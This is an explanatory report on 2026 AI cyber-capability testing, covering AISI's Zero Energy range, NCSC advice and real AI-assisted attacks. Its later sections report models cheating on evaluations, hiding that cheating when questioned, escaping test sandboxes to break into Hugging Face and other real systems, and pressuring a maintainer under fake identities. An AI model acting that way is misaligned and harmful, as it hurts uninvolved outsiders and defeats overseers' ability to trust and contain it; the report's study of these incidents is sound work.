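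The scores leave out some real discoveries. GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating media with AI, that was not among the benchmark's 110 vulnerabilities. The automatic checker only counts flaws on its list, so the researchers had to confirm this one by hand.

AgentCyberRange also has drawbacks that AISI's private ranges avoid. Its files are public, so future models may train on them or on other people's solutions, which would make their scores less meaningful. It also leaves out phishing, cloud account systems and the Windows domains that many companies use to manage staff computers and passwords.

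### Attacks that nobody is watching

A few of AgentCyberRange's networks contain antivirus software, and in some an AI agent plays a defender that reacts to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues found that when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, models could alter the file and quickly regain access. Software that only recognises known malicious files may therefore do little to stop the models.

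The models were much worse at staying unnoticed. They repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract and reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. Scoring is based only on the machines a model takes over, so a noisy attack gets the same score as a quiet one unless a defence stops it. To measure how much the defences help, an evaluator would need to run the same network with them on and off.

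Even a small risk of detection could greatly change the results on The Last Ones. Suppose each of its 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the attack down. A model that never made a technical mistake would finish only about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 72%. Because the range is undefended, its results can't be used to tell which figure is more realistic, and the answer would differ between companies.

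An alarm is useful only if someone responds in time. GPT-5.5's attempts on AgentCyberRange's networks lasted 85 minutes on average, so an attack that began at night could be over before anyone read the logs. Many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks, so a range without defenders is a reasonable approximation of their situation.

Undefended ranges are also becoming too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. AISI warned of this in April 2026, and Sperisen and colleagues made a similar point about ranges of passive, vulnerable systems. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The range had gone from its first completed attack to near saturation in about three months. Ghanem had described defensive tools as part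 of AISI's approach to range design in February 2025, but The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had none.

The planted route is a separate limitation, because a model might be good at following a series of deliberate weaknesses but poor at finding accidental ones. The five-step attack that a model found on one of AISI's own computing systems is some evidence against this, because it depended on an accidental misconfiguration. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. But one success on one system can't show how often a model would find such a route. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, including Zero Energy, which has no planted route.

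## Zero Energy, a cyber range with no planted route

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a harder successor to the range The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI published the first Zero Energy results on 1 December. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the range as a test of whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path in a carefully designed company network where nobody has planted one.

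### A network designed to keep attackers out

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The designers also used *threat modelling*, the practice of listing the ways someone might attack a system and checking that the design addresses each one.

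Zero Energy has separate corporate, management and research divisions. Each runs its own copy of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage staff accounts and computers, so an administrator of one division has no automatic power over the others. AgentCyberRange left out Active Directory. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine, which makes their passwords harder to steal from an ordinary office computer. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software on its machines looks for suspicious programs.

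Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no network login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines, and it had to prove this by recovering the stored form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models this objective and no other guidance.

### Why the planted route matters

In The Last Ones, a model had to find each planted weakness, but there was always one to find, and a known technique would usually work on it. In Zero Energy, a model has to decide which parts of the network might contain a flaw without knowing whether any do, then turn whatever it finds into a working attack.

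If d is the chance that a model discovers a usable route, and e is the chance that it can carry out the attack once it has one, its chance of solving the range is

p = d × e

Neither d nor e can be more than 1, so each must be at least as large as p. A high score on Zero Energy is therefore evidence of both skills. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could come from a lack of either skill. ExploitGym and similar benchmarks supply the flaw, so d is close to 1 and they measure only e.

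Removing the planted route creates other problems for the evaluator. There is no list of planned steps to count, so partial progress is harder to measure. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. If every model had failed, AISI would not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. Once one model had solved the range, another model's failures became much more informative.

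The two models that solved Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did what AISI calls original security research. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

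Some of that novelty may come from the range. A model doesn't need to do research when a familiar technique works on a planted weakness, so earlier models might have behaved similarly if they had needed to. But OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on the same network, so the newer models must account for much of the change. AISI could learn more by closing the route that the models used and running them again. Finding a second route would be stronger evidence of discovery than succeeding again on the first.

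### Twelve solves in twelve runs

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any run.

| Model | Solved | Exact 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
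| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate is p, it succeeds 12 times in a row with probability p¹². Setting p¹² to 0.025, as for the exact intervals on The Last Ones, gives a lower bound for p of about 0.74. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore fail about a quarter of the time and still have produced this result by luck. For GPT-6 Astra, counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce the lower bound from 72% to about 62%.

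This uncertainty would matter little to an attacker who could try again, because with a success rate of 74%, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. It matters more that all the runs attacked a single network, as they did on The Last Ones.

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures among the 15 results would be Sol's is just 1 in 455 if the two models were equally good. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

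Success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, so by that measure Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. However, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as its successor's and cost 2.6 times as much.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost the same, its median run would have used about 187 million, well over the 100 million that AISI allowed per attempt on The Last Ones. This estimate is rough because the prices may differ. An evaluator using that limit might have reported that GPT-6 Astra usually failed.

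### The fastest run

Many reports of the test led with GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives both these figures and the medians. The quickest of 12 runs is a poor guide to a typical one, and someone who started a single run should expect it to take about 15 hours.

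However, an attacker could pay more for a faster result by starting 12 runs at once and stopping them all when the first succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost roughly $9 to $11 an hour, so 12 of them for 5.3 hours would cost between $600 and $700. That is about four times the median cost of one run, but the result would come in about a third of the time. On a monitored network, 12 simultaneous intrusions would also be easier to notice than one.

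The model's five hours and the five months that AISI spent on the range are times for different tasks, although some coverage compared them as if the model had done the same work faster. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. AISI's team had to build and secure an entire working company network, while an attacker needed only one way through. A fair comparison would put human attackers on the same network, with the same starting point and goal.

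AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer". If a range takes five months to build and the next model solves it on every run, evaluators will often be measuring new models with tests designed for older ones. A network that AISI can make harder in stages, by adding protections or defenders, might stay useful for longer than a series of new networks.

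### What made the range easier or harder

The result comes with a long list of qualifications, and they don't all push in the same direction.

AISI turned off the models' safeguards, as in its other tests, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the public version has tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. People who want fuller access have to go through extra vetting.

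An error in the range's router made the test easier than AISI had intended. Zorz quotes AISI's explanation that the error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside of the network. The models still had no passwords, but AISI treats them as having started with a foothold. The error matters because AISI wanted to know whether a model could get through the outer machines, although one could argue that real companies make mistakes with their routers too, and that a range without a planted route should contain accidental flaws.

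The network's protective software worked automatically, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert or shut an attacker out. This also made the attack easier than it would be at a company with round-the-clock monitoring.

Two other gaps in the defences probably helped the models. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections that isolate passwords and other secrets from the rest of the computer, because they worked badly inside simulated machines. The software also lacked every security update since at least the start of September. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind. Many real companies are just as slow to install updates, though a well-run one would not be. Rerunning the test with current updates would show whether the models had relied on flaws that those updates fix.

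The goal was also narrow. The models had to recover an administrator's password, which gives an attacker great power over a network, but they didn't have to remove data, stay in the network for weeks or disrupt the company's work. An attacker with one of those aims would need to take more steps and would have more chances to fail.

The models were at a disadvantage without internet access because they couldn't look up documentation, download tools or read about recently published flaws, all of which a real attacker can do. They had to rely on what they had learnt in training and what they could build on their starting machine. AISI also thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much a model could help a human attacker, so Zero Energy doesn't add to RAND's findings on uplift.

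The network's small size could have made the attack easier, because there was less to explore, or harder, because there were fewer ways in. The network had no staff to trick, none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company, and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to manage logins. A model that is good at attacking Active Directory might do much worse, or much better, against a company that keeps its accounts in the cloud.

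These qualifications help explain why Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, while the same model solved AISI's hardened network every time. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and AISI's network was less hardened than it could have been, with old software, a major protection switched off and nobody watching. The two evaluators also used different targets and gave the model different amounts of time and computing. AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, the company's top level of cybersecurity risk, but anyone using Zero Energy as evidence about "hardened targets" needs to specify which protections were on.

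### A floor for capability

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the test shows some of what the models can do but doesn't find their limit. A perfect score supports that reading, since a model that solves a range every time might also solve a much harder one. Thesis9 adds that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

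However, the models could succeed less often against real companies than they did on Zero Energy, because the router error, the missing protections and the absence of defenders all made success more likely. A model might solve Zero Energy every time and still fail on most well-monitored networks.

The next version of the range will separately measure getting into the network and reaching the goal once inside, which the router error mixed together. Some runs will start outside the network, and others will start with an existing foothold. If o is the chance of getting in from outside and i is the chance of reaching the goal from there, the chance of completing the whole attack is o × i. The published runs mostly measured i and suggest that it is high for this network, but o is still almost unknown. If i were 0.9, the full attack would succeed 9% of the time with an o of 0.1 and 72% of the time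 with an o of 0.8.

Comparing runs from the two starting points would also help companies decide what to spend money on. If models usually fail from outside but succeed from inside, it is well worth paying to keep them out and to detect stolen employee passwords quickly. If they succeed equally often from both, the outer defences add little protection, and the money would be better spent on detecting and containing attacks. The runs from outside need a working barrier between the starting machine and the internal network, so AISI will have to test the range more thoroughly before it tests any models.

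### Adding defenders

Active defenders would be a bigger change. In Irregular's shorter tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of the network attack simulations and GPT-5.6 Sol on 94%. Those scores were too close to the maximum to predict the results on Zero Energy, where one model solved the range in every completed run and the other never did. Both models scored only about 50% on evasion, so strong models still have plenty of room to improve at avoiding detection, a skill they had no reason to use on Zero Energy.

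A range with defenders could also separate models that now get the same score. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance each hour of noticing an attack and stopping it. An attack lasting t hours then survives with probability

s = 0.95ᵗ

At the median times, GPT-6.2 Astra would survive about 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 11%. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run would have had a 76% chance. These are not predictions, because the 5% figure is invented and a faster attack may make more noise per hour. They show that two models that tie at 100% on an undefended network could differ fourfold in success rate on a defended one.

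Defenders' working hours matter too. If a company's security staff leave at 5 p.m. and return at 9 a.m., they are away for 16 hours, just long enough for a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra would need a weekend. An evaluator could test this by giving the defenders realistic shifts and recording when the first alert appeared, when somebody acted on it, and how far the model had got by then.

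Human defenders would make such a test more realistic but less repeatable. They are expensive, vary in skill, and would learn the attacker's habits over 12 runs, so later models would face a better-prepared team. An AI defender starts every run with the same knowledge and can work at night. But its weaknesses would affect every score, and a model might do well only because it had learnt to fool that defender. A test could use both, with the AI defender in every run and human teams in a few to check whether the AI was a reasonable substitute.

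An easier first step would be to save the alerts and logs from undefended runs, mix them with records of normal activity, and ask security analysts to mark when they would have stepped in. This would give a rough estimate of how many of the 23 successful attacks on Zero Energy a competent team would have caught in time, though it wouldn't show how a model reacts to active defenders.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

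The NCSC responded the day AISI published the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC's post also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet recognised standards such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protections.

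The NCSC expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it could not test this, but Irregular's evasion scores give some support to the NCSC's view.

The safeguards on OpenAI's models will protect companies only until open-weight models become similarly capable. KBY Technologies, citing AISI's work, reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level of cyber capability during 2027. Four to six months after GPT-6.2 Astra's mid-November launch would be between March and May. The gap may be wider for long attacks, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but did only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Once an open-weight model can solve a range like Zero Energy, tests with the safeguards off will reasonably represent what anyone with enough computing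 power can do.

The NCSC therefore tells organisations that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It says their first priority should be to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to install updates on the rest within hours instead of days. The second is to replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can update or monitor, and to assume an attacker may already control them. The third is to strengthen everything else with better logins, tested backups and practice at responding to attacks.

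The NCSC acknowledges that most of this is standard advice. Its first priority is the outer edge of a network, which Zero Energy tested least because of the router error. The result still supports that priority indirectly, because if a model that gets inside an undefended network can usually reach its goal, an organisation without a security team depends heavily on keeping it out. Runs that start outside the network should give the first direct evidence of how well a carefully designed edge keeps a model out.

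## Evaluations in which models broke the rules or reached real systems

A score on a hacking exercise is valid only if the model attacked the target it was given. A model that is good at exploiting software may find it easier to exploit the test itself, for example by getting the answer out of the grading software. It may also leave the test and attack other people's computers, which can harm people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators saw both behaviors in 2026.

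### Shortcuts in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of rule-breaking in its own cyber tests. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that aims at the task's goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone, and AISI had not prompted any model to cheat.

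AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs for each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). An AI monitor read the record of each run and flagged suspected cheating. All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%, or about 67 runs. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The rates don't measure how many attempts succeeded.

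More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI infers that a developer's training methods matter a great deal, though five models from two developers are too few to rule out a moderate link between capability and cheating.

Common shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Models had also looked up answers in earlier evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, checked runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task using a solution from the internet. There was one such case for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models.

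AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model did, which is slow. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated any of those results.

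### How invalid successes change a score

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and returns the right answer in 40 of them, but reviewers find that 8 of those 40 used a forbidden shortcut. The evaluator could report any of three scores:

| Treatment of the 8 invalid successes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 40/100 | 40% |
| Count them as failures | 32/100 | 32% |
| Leave those attempts out | 32/92 | 35% |

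Each score depends on a guess about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the eight attempts that used it as failures assumes the model would have failed every time. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well as on the other 92, which is probably generous, because a model has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve. The choice can also change a ranking, since another model with 36 valid successes would rank below this one if the invalid successes counted, but above it if they were treated as failures or left out. The best solution is to close the shortcut and run those eight attempts again.

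A shortcut can still be evidence of capability. Copying a published solution shows only that a model can search the web, but a model that breaks into the grading server has attacked a real system that its owners were trying to protect, which may be harder than the exercise. The evaluator should leave the success out of the exercise's score but still report the break-in as something the model can do.

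In one of AISI's runs, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. Scores alone would not have distinguished this run from an ordinary failure. The break-in attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

### The Hugging Face break-in

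In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the exploit benchmark ExploitGym got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it never intended to release.

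OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how tasks that looked impossible contributed to the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the other 700. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of an outside investigation, about 1,200 agents used the board. They found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

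Most of the agents already had the correct flag but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The missing check also affects how to read OpenAI's results on the benchmark. The company's models together returned correct answers for 700 tasks (78%), although ExploitGym's creators think only 60–70% are achievable. Either that estimate is too low or some of the answers came from routes the benchmark was meant to exclude. Scores from OpenAI's version are therefore best compared with the creators' count of flags captured by any route.

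OpenAI says the incident implies that the abilities AISI measures on its ranges carry over to real systems. The incident is stronger evidence of this than a range score, because nobody had planted an attack route and Hugging Face had staff defending its systems. However, it doesn't provide a success rate. Many agents pooled their work over several days using a lot of computing power, and Hugging Face eventually detected and stopped them.

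### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the exercises connected. It found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, the earliest from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

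The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth case, and that all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had identified that partner as Irregular. Unnoticed internet access is a problem for scoring as well as safety, because a model may have used information that the evaluator thought it couldn't reach.

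AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that AISI found in its own testing on 28 July. An agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI identified 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are less reliable than they would be if the runs were independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

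| Evaluator | Internet access during the test | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, apart from a limited service for installing software | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Left on by mistake | Anthropic, up to three months later |
| AISI | Allowed on purpose | AISI's security team, within about three days |

OpenAI blocked internet access, but this was not enough. Anthropic mistakenly believed it had blocked access. AISI's router error on Zero Energy also shows that such mistakes are easy to make.

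Problems with the tasks contributed at all three organisations. Some of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere when they could not reach their intended target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt suggested that no solution existed within the rules. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed, so faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that learning to cheat can lead to more serious misbehaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Before this training, the model did not go as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Only a few such tasks slip into ordinary training, so their effect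 there could be much smaller.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the target as simulated, because otherwise any model could be excused by its own bad argument.

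Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had acted improperly on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one kind of case, it submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

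### Closing the tests off

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs its tests. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI also searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

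Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to keep its unreleased models off the internet by default when testing them with reduced cyber safeguards. It also expects evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, watch runs as they happen, and state in every prompt what the model may and may not do. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, because falsely telling a model that it has no internet access gives it a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In October, the company also cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

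In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian government cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting agents' permissions and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed some training and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations that use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and AISI found that models often cheat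 without mentioning it in their reasoning. People also need to act on what they see. One OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for the security response in early July did not learn how significant this was.

### Investigation, disclosure and liability

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident two days after the company's first statement, while other AI executives pressed for details. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own findings the same day. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days at OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI made no redactions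 important to their conclusions beyond those they noted.

Six days may be enough to establish what the agents did, but finding the causes takes longer. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the company's own incidents. Anthropic says the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

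The Record reported that the incidents also raised questions about who is liable when a model under test attacks an outsider. Computer-crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and no employee chose these targets, so a negligence claim against the evaluator seems a better fit. AISI has said that it did not reconsider the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and OpenAI has said that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. Such admissions help other evaluators avoid the same mistakes, but they could also help someone suing the organisation that made them. Without some protection for prompt disclosure, legal risk may lead companies to publish less.

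### What containment costs

AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. But an offline model can't look up the answers, so its successes are easier to trust.

The gain in safety is large because evaluators run so many tests. If r is the chance that a run harms an outsider, the chance of at least one such run in n independent runs is

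1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Anthropic's six cases in 141,006 runs amount to a break-in rate of about 0.004% per run. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of including at least one break-in, so a very low rate per run is not reassuring. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs hit the same organisation.

Testing without internet access is less realistic, but this matters less when a model succeeds anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs without internet access, so access could not have raised its score. The lost realism matters more when a model fails, because the evaluator may conclude that the model is safe. A reasonable compromise is to run every test offline first, then repeat only the important failures with local copies of common tools and documentation. If doubt remains, a few closely supervised runs with limited internet access could resolve it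 at far less risk than thousands of unsupervised ones.

Monitoring can also make a model look much weaker than it is. An attempt on The Last Ones can take about 1,000 turns. If a monitor wrongly stopped one turn in every 1,000, only about 37% of such attempts would run to the end. Having a person check each alarm and resume the run when it is false would avoid most of this problem, but the evaluator would then need staff day and night.

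Requiring every task to be solvable is harder to reconcile with realism. On a range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy, AISI can't know in advance that a solution exists. An evaluator could let the model end a run by reporting that it has found no way in, and give credit for an honest report. This would reduce the pressure to look for answers outside the test, but it might also make the model give up on a network it could have broken into with a few more hours of work.

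## Real attacks carried out with AI

The Hugging Face break-in is evidence of what agents can do to a real company, but nobody at OpenAI chose the target, so it isn't evidence of how criminals and spies use the same models. Test scores aren't either, because the evaluator supplies the goal. The evidence about real attackers comes mostly from AI developers and security companies, each of which sees only part of an attack.

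### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude Code tool. After investigating for ten days, it concluded that a group was using the tool to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

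The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the attackers got into roughly 10–17% of their targets. That rate isn't comparable with a success rate on a cyber range, because Anthropic doesn't say how often the attackers tried each target or how well defended the targets were.

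Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the system that ran Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. They decided whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the network, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes, or between 1% and 14% of the total time.

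Claude's share of the work is a poor measure of how much the attack depended on people. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, so a long series of routine scans counts for far more than one decision about where to attack. People also had to catch Claude's mistakes. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of the information it presented as discoveries was already public. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

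A few human checks can make a large difference. Left alone, a model that succeeds at each step nine times in ten finishes a 32-step attack in about 3% of its runs, and three runs have about a 10% chance of including a success. Now suppose a person checks the result after every eight steps and makes the model repeat a failed stage up to twice. Each stage then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.9⁸)³ ≈ 0.82

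and all four stages succeed about 44% of the time, although the model is no better than before.

This may explain how the spies succeeded with models that were still failing long tests. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, but none could finish it. The spies had got into several real organisations six months earlier. Their targets may have been easier than the simulation, but testing a model on its own probably understates what a skilled operator can do with it.

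### What outsiders could check

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so other security companies had little to compare with their own records. Anthropic could see only the attackers' use of Claude, so it may have missed work they did by hand or with other tools.

The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected a claim that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. This matters because Anthropic treats the pace of the attack as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is too fast for a person to type each one, but an ordinary script could send them just as fast, so the pace alone doesn't show how much the model was deciding for itself.

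Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts found the attackers' tools unsophisticated and mostly open source. The analysts thought the attack was new in how the attackers coordinated the tools and in the volume of work. Anthropic says much the same. Woodward and Rogoyski also complain that AI developers mix product announcements with frightening claims about their models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming to have powerful models, and it ends its report by recommending AI for defence. But it also had to admit that attackers had got past its safeguards, which it seems unlikely to have invented.

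### A zero-day exploit written with AI

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. Google found the exploit and alerted the software's maker, steps that "may have prevented" the attack.

The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that tools that look for crashes tend to miss. Anthropic's searches of real software that spring had concentrated on memory errors. Attackers may therefore be using models successfully on a type of flaw that those searches largely left out.

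Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had the tidy layout and long explanations typical of a model, along with an invented severity score. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals both find the flaw and exploit it. It does not name the model, but doesn't think it was Google's Gemini. The evidence that a model helped write the exploit is stronger than the evidence that it helped find the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

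In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI mainly made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. Even in May, it found that attackers most often used models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Some worked on a larger scale, such as the North Korean group APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them.

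### Break-ins at government bodies

Other attackers have used AI agents to carry out the break-in itself. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that one group compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent helped the group at each stage from first entry to moving between machines, and in some cases the group stole the data it wanted.

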